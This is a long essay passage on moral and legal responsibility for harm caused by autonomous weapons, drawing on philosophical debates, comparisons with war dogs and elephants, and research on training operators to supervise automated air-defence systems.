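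A more basic problem is whether accepting blame can make a person blameworthy. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether someone could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. If a mother promises to pay her neighbour for any window her son breaks, and he breaks one, she owes the neighbour the money and probably an explanation. But she didn't break the window, and her promise doesn't make her careless. An officer can likewise take on duties to explain and to pay by accepting them. If she deserves blame for launching a weapon she didn't understand, she deserves it whether or not she accepted those duties.

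### Groups, and the person who said yes

If no individual is responsible, perhaps the group is. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and get evidence about the options, and has the control to choose between them. A navy might well meet these conditions. A developer at one company, a tester at another and a commander in the army together probably don't, because they never form a common judgment.

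Isaac Taylor (2024), in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the main theories of collective responsibility and concluded that they will be of "limited use", because either the theory doesn't fit the case or the group is responsible in a sense that doesn't solve the problems of having no responsible individual. A family that wanted to know who killed their son may get little from hearing that the Ministry of Defence did. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) is more optimistic about collective responsibility, but would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop.

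Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that it is mostly unnecessary to look for a group to hold responsible, because one or more people will almost always have decided to deploy the weapon, and they are "ultimately and obviously" responsible for that decision and everything that follows. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, applies this argument to weapons that nobody watches. If people set the targets and limits beforehand, he argues, the weapon can extend their will instead of replacing it, and it stays clear who is responsible.

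Wood is right that someone nearly always orders the launch, a fact some philosophers overlook. But holding that person responsible for "everything that follows" seems too strong. If a tester hid bad results from the commander who ordered the launch, few people would place all the blame on the commander. Taylor replied to Wood in a short piece, *Responsibility for What?* (2024), whose title is a fair question to ask him.

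### Whether anyone would enforce it

Even a fair assignment of responsibility may achieve little if the people who have to enforce it are unwilling to. A published commentary on Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal makes this objection, citing the 2021 Kabul drone strike, for which no one was punished. It also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that the American military justice system depends heavily on soldiers' own accounts of what they did. Commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, and they may be reluctant to start an investigation that could reach their own decisions. Outsiders have limited means to press for an investigation. In 2010, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time, while it employed thousands of people to manage public opinion.

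The commentary also describes the opposite danger, that officers who were reliably blamed for mistakes might refuse to use a weapon even when it would save lives, because people rarely get blamed for failing to act. An official at the American drug regulator recalled that in the early 1980s his team was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

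The objection is about whether assigning responsibility does any good, so it can't show that nobody is responsible. The evidence of leniency is also mixed, since the US military disciplined people for the Kunduz hospital attack. But the objection matters for proposals such as Taddeo and Blanchard's, which rely on armed forces to audit themselves.

In the 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler agrees that institutions are the problem but draws a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not the technology. He holds developers responsible for design flaws they could foresee, operators for their judgment in context, commanders ultimately for authorising the weapon, and states for the rules that govern it. In his view, a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable has not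 earned the authority to delegate killing to it. He worries most about a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation steps let leaders feel that a machine has approved the killing for them.

Filler also warns that keeping records isn't the same as holding anyone to account. A perfect log can show who authorised an attack, but someone still has to read it and act on it. His remedies are better education, clearer authorisation and a named person for each accepted risk, but all depend on the same institutions that chose the gap. An army could close a gap it chose, but there is little reason to expect that it will if its officers benefit from vague lines of responsibility.

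Elke Schwarz objects to the whole enterprise in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), an essay in Ethics & International Affairs. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to the people one's actions affect, as fellow humans. She argues that work on "responsible AI" has mostly become a search for ways to make weapons comply with the law, and that lawful conduct is not always ethical. She thinks people should ask whether what they are doing now will lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make a weapon compliant.

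Schwarz is right that assigning duties clearly could make it easier to start using a weapon that nobody should have built. An army can assign every responsibility correctly and still kill more people than before. But her question about where military technology is heading doesn't replace the older question of who is responsible for a particular strike. A woman whose husband was killed in a strike still wants to know who will answer to her for his death.

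### Five reasonable people

A hypothetical case shows where these views differ. An enemy hides truck-mounted rocket launchers under camouflage nets, and an army hunts them with autonomous drones. Five people do their jobs carefully.

| Person | What they did | Why it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Taught the software to recognise launchers under nets | The enemy had begun using nets, and errors on the old test pictures did not increase |
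| Tester | Approved the update after trials with 2,000 vehicles, including farm trailers | No farmer in the region was known to cover a trailer |
| Supply officer | Gave green tarpaulins to families in a camp | It was raining and the tents leaked |
| Configurer | Drew the search area around an empty road | He had pictures from that morning, as the rules required |
| Commander | Ordered the attack after checking a map of the camps | The camp lay outside the area, and the launchers were firing on a town |

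In the afternoon, a stream floods the camp. Some families move up to the road and hang tarpaulins over farm trailers to sleep under. At dusk, a drone misidentifies one of the trailers as a hidden launcher and kills four people. They would have lived if any one of the five had acted differently, but none of the five knew enough to foresee the deaths.

People may want four different things from those responsible: blame, a duty to answer for what happened, a duty to repair the loss as far as possible, and a duty to prevent recurrence by changing whatever led to it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) also separates different senses of responsibility for harm caused by AI. Separating them reduces much of the disagreement about whether anyone is morally responsible for a shared decision.

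Blame is the hardest to place. Schulzke would divide it according to what each level contributed, but all five contributions were faultless, so there is no blame to divide. Himmelreich would blame the commander only if she had been negligent or reckless. Taddeo and Blanchard could blame someone who had accepted the blame, but only if the drone counted as non-lethal, which is doubtful for an attack on a launcher with a crew. Sparrow would probably treat the drone as a stray shell and hold the commander responsible, and Wood would also hold her responsible. If being responsible means that she deserves punishment, that seems harsh.

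The army as a whole is a better candidate for moral responsibility than the five members who contributed, because its offices held nearly all the relevant facts and nobody had the job of putting them together. But if someone decided to save money by doing without such a post, that person would be a sixth contributor and might well be to blame. If nobody had any reason to think of creating one, the army seems about as innocent as the five members.

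So there may be nobody to blame for these four deaths, but autonomy isn't the reason. The same five decisions could kill the same family if the drone were replaced by a tired gunner with binoculars. This matters for Sparrow's argument because he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. We need evidence to tell whether autonomous weapons produce more of these blameless combinations than human gunners do, since philosophers can't settle that by examining the concept of autonomy.

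A duty to answer is much easier to assign. On Himmelreich's view, the commander must explain why she took the risk. Schulzke and Filler give reasons to question the others about their own parts, though the supply officer had nothing to do with the weapon. Schwarz would add that they owe the explanation to the surviving relatives, whereas armies usually explain themselves internally. The relatives could then learn who made each decision and why, which is most of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, though they would still have no one to blame.

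Repairing a harm doesn't require that anyone was at fault. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith, 2022) proposes that institutions split accountability into parts, such as compensation, career damage, criminal liability and public disapproval, and assign each part separately. For example, the manufacturer might pay the victims while the commander loses a promotion. To find a fair division, people should ask what they would agree to if they didn't know their own position in the system.

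Under that test, the state or the manufacturer would probably have to pay in the case of the family under the tarpaulin. The commander would keep their career unless punishing blameless officers made the others much more careful. The result depends on whose positions count. If only the people who build and use the weapon take part, they have a strong reason to agree on small payments, so the people it might kill need to be included.

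The duty to prevent recurrence falls on whoever can change something. The developer can add covered trailers to the training pictures, the tester can try them on the range, the supply officer can order orange tarpaulins, and someone in the army can make sure that configurers hear when a camp moves. Taddeo and Blanchard's audits and Filler's named risk-holders are most useful for prevention, so the institutional objection is also most serious here, because an army that avoids investigating its mistakes will fail to learn from them. Prevention can also create blame where there was none, since nobody who has read a report explaining how the family died can call a second such death unforeseeable.

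## What the handling of working animals teaches, and where the comparison fails

Armies have faced a similar problem for thousands of years, because a war elephant or an attack dog also decides for itself whom to hurt. Matthew Hipple, an American naval officer, notes in The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* that a war dog fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A dog also learns from repeated examples, so its trainer can't list in advance everything it will do. Hardly anyone thinks it makes sense to blame a dog.

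Hipple concludes too quickly that history has taught people not to be afraid of autonomous weapons. Military dogs today mostly search and guard, and when a search dog makes a mistake, the usual result is a wasted search. But armies have a lot of practice preparing people to work with animals they can't fully control, and some of that experience may be useful to the people who supervise autonomous weapons.

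### Who answers for a dangerous animal

Under an old rule of English common law, someone who keeps an animal and knows it is dangerous must pay for the harm it does, even if they took every care. Lawyers call this the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". Courts presume that the keeper of a lion knows it is dangerous, but someone hurt by a dog has to prove that the keeper knew that particular dog was dangerous, which is why Americans speak of a "one-bite rule". England replaced the common-law rule with a similar statute in 1971.

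The rule matters most when control has failed, although Feldman and colleagues cite it as a sign that people have long known how to control dangerous animals. Under it, a keeper may have to pay for the harm without having done anything wrong. In the case of the family under the tarpaulin, a rule like this might make the army pay once it knew that its software mistook covered trailers for launchers. But it wouldn't show that anyone deserved blame, and a prosecutor couldn't use it to prove a crime.

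In *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021), the philosopher Deane-Peter Baker compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries and military dogs, and concludes that some of the most common ethical objections to the weapons are overstated or misguided. A British training tool made with Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, explains his point about accountability in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* If a dog unexpectedly attacks someone, people hold its owner or handler to account, and may also question the trainer or even the breeder. If the authorities kill the dog, they do it for public safety, not as a punishment. Nobody thinks the dog's independence leaves a gap in accountability, so on this view a weapon's independence doesn't remove the responsibility of its operator or developer.

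This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that autonomy alone makes responsibility impossible, but a weaker one to Sparrow, who asked whether holding the commander responsible would be fair. Chips, an American army dog in the Second World War, is a hard case for the British tool's claim that accountability for a dog is never an issue. *Employing Military Working Dogs in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Spook and Campbell, 2024) retells how a machine gun opened fire from what looked like a grass-covered hut. Chips broke away from his handler, ran in and attacked the crew, and four Italian soldiers came out. If Chips had run into the wrong hut and mauled a farmer, the handler would have had to explain himself, but he probably would not have deserved much blame for an attack he didn't order.

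The tool's own example of dog-sitting is more useful. You look after a new neighbour's dog, and the neighbour leaves you a note about its food and favourite toy. You are accountable if the dog bites the postman, but the neighbour shares that accountability if they didn't tell you in the note that it hates postmen. An operator who receives new software on Monday and supervises it on Tuesday is much more like the dog-sitter than like a handler who has worked with the same dog for years. So whoever hands over a weapon should have to tell the next person its known faults, and should check that the person can recognise them.

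### War elephants

Feldman and colleagues modelled their scheme of fighters and AI operators on war elephants. They say their historical examples come from one book, John Kistler's *War Elephants*. Some of these stories are more reliable than others.

The division between a war elephant's driver and its fighters is probably older than Pyrrhus, the Greek king who took twenty elephants to Italy in 280 BC and has been credited with it. The Greek geographer Strabo, drawing on an ambassador who had visited the Indian court about twenty years before Pyrrhus's campaign, wrote that an Indian war elephant carried a driver and three archers. Pyrrhus may have added the tower on the elephant's back, since *Elephants in Greek & Roman Warfare* (Cartwright, 2016) dates such towers to the 270s BC.

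On a war elephant, the driver watched the animal while the archers watched the enemy, so each could notice things that the other missed. In Skitka's experiment, a second person who monitored the same gauges made no measurable difference. An army that wants a second supervisor to be useful should give that person different information from the first, and have the two practise interrupting each other.

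Cartwright also writes, probably exaggerating, that an elephant would obey only the rider who had spent years training it. Trautmann (2025), in *Alexander and the Elephants*, describes how Alexander the Great's men caught elephants that a fleeing people had left by the Indus, put drivers on them and added them to the army. Elephants must therefore have been able to accept new drivers, even if the change took time and skilled people.

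The best-known story comes from the siege of Megara in about 266 BC. According to Polyaenus's *Stratagems*, the defenders smeared pigs with pitch, set them alight and drove them at the elephants of King Antigonus Gonatas, which panicked and scattered. Antigonus then ordered his trainers to raise elephants among pigs, so that the elephants would get used to the sight and noise of pigs.

Gerrard, in *Were pigs set on fire to fight elephants?*, rates the story "half true". Polyaenus and Aelian, the two ancient authors who tell it, wrote more than three hundred years after the siege and collected unusual tricks. But the details suggest that both used an earlier source, and several ancient authors mention that elephants feared the squealing of pigs. Feldman and colleagues add that the panic broke the siege, which Polyaenus doesn't say.

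There is better evidence that familiarity calms elephants. Trautmann discusses a physiologist's 1936 study of a circus elephant that had lived in a city for years. Elevated trains and fire engines didn't bother her, but she became restless when something moved behind her where she couldn't see it. Circus staff also reported that a herd calmly ate its hay through a violent thunderstorm, but the staff expected a stray zebra or a strange dog to cause trouble. Training of this kind seems to work for little beyond what an animal has already encountered.

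Antigonus's method had the same weakness. His elephants had run from burning pigs, but he got them used to ordinary ones. An army whose software has mistaken a covered trailer for a launcher could make a similar mistake if it adds only daylight pictures of covered trailers to the training data. Investigators should recreate an accident as closely as they safely can, and then test the weapon and its operators on variations.

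In their 2024 paper, Feldman and colleagues support a warning about drone swarms that lose contact with a story that may not have happened. They write that at Alexander's battle against King Darius in 331 BC, Darius's elephants lost their drivers in a crush and lashed out in all directions. But Trautmann notes that the surviving accounts of the fighting don't mention Darius's fifteen elephants, which may have arrived too late. The story sounds more like Alexander's battle in India five years later, when his cavalry pushed the enemy's horsemen back among their own elephants. The warning may be right, but it needs evidence from drone swarms.

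### The chisel and the mallet

The Roman historian Livy, quoted in *Flaubert's elephants* (2007), wrote that elephant drivers carried a carpenter's chisel and a mallet. To kill an elephant that turned on its own side, the driver put the chisel where the head joins the neck and struck it as hard as he could. Livy says that the Carthaginian general Hasdrubal introduced this method, and that drivers killed more elephants than the enemy did.

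Trautmann gives a reason to be careful with Livy, who wrote about two hundred years after Hasdrubal. By then the Romans had given up war elephants and believed the animals were a greater danger to their own side than to the enemy, and Trautmann argues that this belief influenced how later authors retold earlier battles. He doesn't deny that an elephant without its driver could hurt whoever was nearby. The chisel is plausible, but it is uncertain how often anyone used it.

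If the story is true, it shows what an emergency stop requires. The driver had the tool with him and needed nobody's permission, but he had only a few seconds before the elephant reached his own infantry, and he had to kill an animal he might have worked with for years. The tool was also useless if an arrow had already killed him, and losing its driver might be what made the elephant run wild. Nobody could have stopped the twelve drones either, because they had no radio. Operators should practise stopping the weapon often enough to do it without hesitating, and some exercises should begin with the person holding the stop button out of action.

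It also helps if handlers can stop an animal without killing it. Feldman and colleagues describe a campaign in 1023 in which saboteurs drugged the drinking water of Sultan Mahmud's elephants, and the animals rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered the elephants killed, but their drivers regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. If operators can stop a weapon only by destroying it, they will probably wait too long. They also need to be able to pause it or send it home, and to practise choosing between these options.

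### How a dog and a handler become a team

Modern dog training is much better documented. *Dogs on Duty* (Comanse, 2025) reports that the United States has about 1,600 military working dogs. A single unit in San Antonio, the 341st Training Squadron, supplies the dogs and teaches their handlers.

To teach a dog to find explosives, a trainer typically begins by pairing the smell with a toy. Next, the dog gets the toy only if it sits or freezes when it finds the smell. The trainer then moves the search to new places, adds distractions such as food, and includes some searches with nothing to find. Handlers learn separately, usually with experienced dogs.

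A trained dog and a trained handler have to work together for a time before an evaluator tests them as a pair. The US Army has long required teams to find at least 95% of hidden explosives samples or 90% of hidden drug samples. Teams normally repeat the test every year. A dog that gets a new handler has to pass again with that person, even if both have passed with other partners, because a good handler may misread an unfamiliar dog.

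A team that passes a test with a 95% pass mark may not reliably find 95% of explosives. If the evaluator hides twenty samples and allows one miss, a team that finds only 85% on average would still pass about 18% of the time (0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹). Daily training records cover far more searches, so they are often a better guide than the annual test. An army that certifies the operators of a weapon should likewise keep the results of every exercise, including the bad ones.

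Certification also does little good if commanders don't know what the team can do. Spook and Campbell, writing for the US Army's centre for lessons learned, found that the National Training Center in California had hosted only three dogs since 2022, and that combat commanders were unfamiliar with how to use them. The Army also stopped funding its course for off-leash explosives dogs. It expects to run out of these dogs between 2030 and 2032, and restarting the course would take two to three years. Skill at supervising a rarely used weapon could disappear in the same way.

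### What the handler expects to find

A handler can also make a dog less reliable. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues published an experiment with 18 certified teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four rooms in a church twice. The researchers told the handlers that a room might contain up to three hidden samples, and that a piece of red paper would mark the location of a sample in some rooms. The rooms contained no drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

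One room had red paper, another had hidden sausages and tennis balls to tempt the dogs, a third had both in the same place, and the fourth had neither. The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches (15%) ended with no alert. In the rooms with red paper, alerts clustered at the paper, which had more effect than the sausages and balls on where the teams alerted. The dogs presumably didn't know what the paper meant, so the difference must have come from the handlers.

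There are two likely explanations. A handler who expects a find may slow down, stare or lean towards the spot, and the dog may react to that. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until a psychologist showed that the horse was watching for tiny movements by the people asking the questions. Alternatively, the dog may have done nothing special, and the handler called an alert anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the observers recorded what the handlers reported.

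Because it used no real samples, the experiment also couldn't measure how many the teams would have found. People the handlers had reason to trust had lied to them, which would rarely happen at work. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, so the paper markers seem to have changed where teams alerted more than how often. The teams may have alerted so often because they expected samples in every room, but this is a guess, because no group of handlers was told that the rooms were empty. The experiment is good evidence that a handler's beliefs can affect where a team alerts, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often working dogs are wrong.

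To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose police have a tip that a suitcase contains explosives, and such tips are right 20% of the time. Their dog alerts to 90% of suitcases with explosives and 5% of harmless ones. If it alerts, the chance that the suitcase contains explosives rises from 20% to 82%. Now suppose the handler has heard the tip, and this raises the rate of false alerts on suspected suitcases from 5% to 50%. The same alert then raises the chance to only 31%. The handler thinks the tip and the alert are independent evidence, but his knowledge of the tip has made a false alert more likely.

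A person's beliefs can influence software through its settings, even though it can't react to an operator leaning forward as an animal might. A configurer who is sure that a barn hides a rocket launcher may draw the search area around the barn and lower the threshold until the software reports a launcher. To the commander, that report looks like independent confirmation. Configurers should therefore write down their settings and their reasons for them before they see the results. Exercises should include some searches with no targets, so that people don't learn to expect an enemy every time, and nobody in the room, including the instructor, should know which searches those are.

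### Dogs under tanks and dogs in tunnels

The Soviet Union's anti-tank dogs are the usual example of training that didn't match combat. From the 1930s, Soviet trainers taught dogs to look for food under tanks, so that they would run under German tanks with explosives strapped to their backs. In the usual account, the dogs trained with stationary or Soviet tanks. At the front in 1941, some dogs ran from moving tanks and gunfire back to their own trenches, while others preferred Soviet tanks because they recognized the smell of diesel.

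The Soviet army certainly trained and used such dogs, but the story about diesel is doubtful, because most of its prewar tanks ran on petrol, as German tanks did. Soviet claims that the dogs destroyed about 300 tanks are no more reliable. Dogs trained in quiet conditions could plausibly have panicked in battle, but the story is too poorly documented to use as evidence.

The dogs that Israel has used in Gaza's tunnels since 2023 are a better example. Spook and Campbell report that dogs need to get used to working underground from a young age. Otherwise the echoes, moving air, changes in temperature, tight spaces and poor light make them worse at detecting things. This is the judgement of a British army dog officer they interviewed, not the result of a trial, but instructors can use his list of the conditions that cause trouble. The certificate for an autonomous weapon should likewise list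 the conditions in which the operator and the software have trained together, such as snow, and be valid only in those conditions.

### Where the comparison fails

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that comparing robots with animals is misleading because animals are living things that can suffer and robots are machines that can't. They also argue that liability for the two should differ, because a dog's owner can only train a creature that already exists, whereas people design a robot from the start. The philosopher John Danaher quotes this argument at length in his reply, *Are robots like animals?* (2019). Johnson and Verdicchio agree that the people behind a robot should be liable, but as the makers of a somewhat unpredictable product.

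Danaher answers that no single person fully understands a complex robot, and that its software may be opaque even to the team that built it. People have also shaped dogs through breeding for thousands of years. Danaher is right that Johnson and Verdicchio overstate how much designers know. But the developer in the mission with twelve drones could decide that a drone would be unable to recognise ambulances, and no breeder has that kind of control over a dog. An inquiry that followed the comparison with dogs would start with the handler and turn to the breeder only if something seemed odd. After a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado, such an inquiry would have started with the crew and might never have reached the people who had defined an enemy missile so broadly. The comparison with products is better for finding out who caused a fault like that.

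Danaher also makes a point about control that holds weapons to a stricter standard than dogs. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes he had put in its brain. Nobody requires dog owners to implant such electrodes, probably because it would be cruel. So people have incomplete control over animals partly because they think animals deserve some freedom. An army can't use that reason to excuse leaving out a way to stop a weapon, unless the weapon deserves freedom too.

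A bigger difference is that machines can be copied. Hipple notes that each dog needs its own training, while a factory can reproduce a machine's programming on an industrial scale once engineers have mastered it. He counts this in the machines' favour, but copying also reproduces the faults. Suppose each of 100 dogs has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. On average one will fail, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. If 100 drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that the day's weather triggers a fault in it, the average is still one failure a day, but on 99 days out of 100 no drone fails, and on the other day all 100 fail together. An operator who has watched her drone work perfectly for two months has therefore learned very little about the risk of them all failing at once.

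This weakens one of the handler's main sources of confidence, a long history with one animal. It also makes the scienter rule stricter than it is for dogs. When one drone attacks an ambulance, everyone who uses the same software has been warned, provided that somebody tells them, whereas a dog's bite is a warning only about that dog. Copying also has a benefit, because a developer can correct a fault once and send the correction to every drone, while Antigonus's trainers had to raise each elephant among pigs. But the correction may also change how the weapon behaves, so each new version of the software counts as a new partner, and an operator may get one every week.

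Handlers also rely on signals that software doesn't give. Having lived around dogs, they can often tell from a dog's breathing, ears or pace that it is tired, distracted or unsure. Software may report its usual high confidence even when an image is unlike those it was trained on. The neural-network displays that Feldman and colleagues propose might help, but operators would have to learn what each pattern means, and someone would have to show that the patterns predict mistakes. Until then, telling operators to develop a feel for the machine, as handlers do with dogs, could make them more confident without improving their judgment.

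Handlers also usually have one dog each, while an operator may have dozens of drones. She can't know each drone as a handler knows a dog, and if they all run the same software, there may be little to learn about each one. The practices most worth copying are those that don't depend on a bond with an animal: warning the next person about known faults, running tests in which there is no target to find, and practising how to stop the animal or weapon. These would help an operator who first saw the weapon last week, and many operators will probably start with that little experience.

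## Training a person to supervise an automated weapon

A new operator of an automated weapon has to learn when to overrule it. Using it will teach her very little, because most of the time it works properly without her. Someone learning to fire a gun by hand can start with slow targets and move on to fast ones. The operator of an automated weapon has to start with the hardest part of the job, because the weapon handles the easy targets and she is needed only in the rare cases when its software is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation.

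Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a related "Catch-22". An army automates a task because the machine does it better than people, then expects a person to notice when the machine makes a mistake. Their report for the Army Research Laboratory came out of Hawley's work on the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and details the faults in the crews' training.

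Automation can also stop people from becoming experts. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that software which filters information hides the raw data that experts use, so beginners never learn the patterns in it and get used to waiting for the machine's answer. A Patriot operator who has only ever seen the label "anti-radiation missile" may not know what a descending jet looks like on radar.

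One possible remedy is to let trainees start on less automated equipment. Hawley and colleagues raise this as an open question. An instructor could try it cheaply by switching off the software's labels in a simulator for the first few weeks, so that trainees have to classify each aircraft themselves before they see the software's classification.

### Designing the course

The designer of a good course starts with the whole job, asking what the operator must notice, decide and do, and then breaks each answer into smaller parts until reaching things the trainees can already do. This is fairly easy for setting up a launcher, because the steps come in a fixed order. In an air battle, however, the operator moves between tasks as things happen, and several sequences may work equally well, so counting missed steps is a poor measure of how well she did.

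Hawley and colleagues list eight faults they routinely saw in air-defence and Army training. The most basic is poor job analysis. Course designers are tempted to update an old task list, even when the job has changed as much as it did for Patriot crews once they had to deal with ballistic missiles. Another is enthusiasm for simulators and games before anyone has worked out what trainees need to practise in them.

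Next, the designer chooses scenarios, which make up most of the curriculum for a job like this. Each scenario needs an event that requires the skill being taught. For example, trainees can't practise questioning labels if every label in the simulator is correct. The mistake at this stage is to teach about the job in a classroom instead, which Hawley and colleagues see as a common workaround when designers don't know exactly what the job requires.

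Trainees then need what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which a coach watches closely and tells them what to change. Hawley and colleagues thought much of the training in Patriot units was more like free play, in which a crew fought a simulated battle without close supervision. They also criticised the belief that anyone who has done a job can teach it. About ten years later, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, found that Patriot batteries still made training an extra duty for someone with another job. Many of these trainers had received little or no preparation, and one was a junior soldier with a "knack for teaching".

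Neglecting the after-action review that follows each exercise is another of the eight faults. The review needs to explain why each decision was right or wrong, as well as replay events. For example, a trainee who never fires at anything will correctly spare a friendly aircraft, but the same habit will stop her from firing at a real missile.

Armies often test trainees on single tasks, and Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every one of these tests and still be "clueless" about fighting an air battle. Courses also tend to have a fixed length, so some people leave before they are ready. Trainees should instead leave when they can handle whole scenarios of known difficulty, however long that takes.

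The Army did not fix these problems quickly. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes a unit that trained in 2005 and 2006 to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, which an army that records only completion would have counted as a success, but its soldiers and crews did not reach the required performance.

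Skills also fade, so operators need retesting. Israeli Patriot operators take regular hands-on exams, and anyone who fails is automatically taken off alert duty. For a weapon whose software changes often, it would make sense to retest operators after each major update as well as at regular intervals.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, the ability to do the job well when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that something is unusual and work out what to do about it. An operator needs routine expertise first, since she can't notice that a track is odd until she knows what normal ones look like.

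The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Drills can make a crew overconfident, because soldiers who perform them perfectly tend to think they are ready for combat. Hawley and colleagues also criticise the "crawl, walk, run" method when instructors use it to keep trainees from making mistakes, because people learn quickly from failure. They cite Klein and Linda Pierce's warning that most crews could become adaptive but most won't, and suggest this is mainly because it takes long hours of practice.

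Graves and colleagues still saw mostly drills when they watched Patriot units train. Crews had to make a decision beyond putting tasks in order about once in every two simulated battles. When a crew did badly, the trainers usually reran the same scenario or a close variant, and the crew tended to repeat its earlier steps. However, 16 of the 20 soldiers who later tested the researchers' training program said they had already learned methods for solving problems in an engagement. Their unit may have been better than most, or they may have counted drills as problem-solving.

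Adaptive expertise also requires knowing the machine's weaknesses. To judge how far to trust it, operators should know how reliable it is, why it fails, and which situations make failure more likely. The developer must first find these weaknesses by testing the weapon to its limits, and then be what Hawley and colleagues call "brutally honest" about the results. Even then, they doubt whether well-prepared operators could always tell when to trust the machine.

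### How long preparation takes

Hawley and colleagues compared American Patriot crews with people in two similar jobs.

| Job | Preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | 19-week course, over half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit | About 9 months |
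| Israeli Patriot officer | Operator, leadership and tactics courses, with long periods in a unit between them | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 4 months at an academy, then 2–3 years as an apprentice | 28–40 months |

The Israeli officers began as ordinary operators, at first only observing under supervision. The best became officer candidates, and after their officer courses they spent another year in a unit before they could serve on an alert crew. Their operator training was all about fighting air battles, with none on maintenance. At the American air traffic academy, each student had roughly two instructors, one to coach and one to check particular skills. A controller who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, though an experienced one might finish it faster.

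Hawley and colleagues also cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. At 40 hours a week, nine months is only about 1,600 hours, while 31 months is about 5,400, but both totals include leave, paperwork and other duties, not just practice. The estimate also comes from general research on expertise.

The comparison suggests that American preparation was short, but it doesn't show that longer preparation prevents shootdowns. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the Israeli crews, and say that neither comparison necessarily shows how long training should be. The 31 months also included officer training. Still, it is hard to see why learning to supervise a missile battery should take a third as long as learning to direct airliners.

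When Graves and colleagues did their research, in about 2015, the enlisted course lasted 20 weeks, almost the same as before. New lieutenants had a 12-week air-defence phase that covered other weapons as well as Patriot. Warrant officers, who are technical specialists chosen from experienced sergeants, had a 35-week course. The researchers saw only lieutenants serving as tactical control officer, the person who runs the crew, so the people with the least Patriot training were making the firing decisions. The Army may have changed its courses since then.

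### What trials of new training methods found

Graves and colleagues built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, a computer program with five modules of increasing difficulty, to give new operators more practice at making decisions. Trainees look at still pictures of a radar screen, choose what to do and pick the facts that influenced their choice. The program then compares their answers with those of a panel of experienced Patriot soldiers.

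Twenty soldiers tried the training for an average of two hours and 13 minutes. They scored 76% in the easiest module and between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. Afterwards, they rated their skills before and after the training on a scale from 0 to 7. The improvement in their ratings was statistically significant in six of 11 areas. The average rating for prioritizing tasks, for example, rose from 3.9 to 4.9.

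This is weak evidence that the program works. The trial had no control group, and the soldiers gave both ratings after the training, when they might have expected to see some progress. With 11 comparisons, a few may look significant by chance, and none of the six would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The six did not include dealing with a wrongly classified track, the skill that might have saved the Tornado in 2003. The trial does show that unclassified pictures can present Patriot soldiers with problems they find hard.

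A stronger experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), tested whether people check a machine more carefully after seeing it fail. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, half the students used an aid that worked perfectly, while the other half saw it miss two of ten faults.

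In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning did not notice, compared with two of the eleven who had seen the aid miss faults before. The second group also looked at the system's readings more often when no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the first group.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the second had learned in training. The spacecraft was simulated, so that failure harmed no one, but an operator of a real weapon might learn the same lesson only after letting it shoot down an airliner. Armies should therefore make sure that operators first experience a failure in a simulator.

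The training had no effect on a different kind of error, following a wrong diagnosis. When the last fault in the test came with a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever group they were in. In an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't check more when the aid was silent. Operators of a weapon should practise with both missed targets and wrong labels, because experience of one may not prepare them for the other.

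About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong, so a course has to teach people what the readings mean as well as remind them to check.

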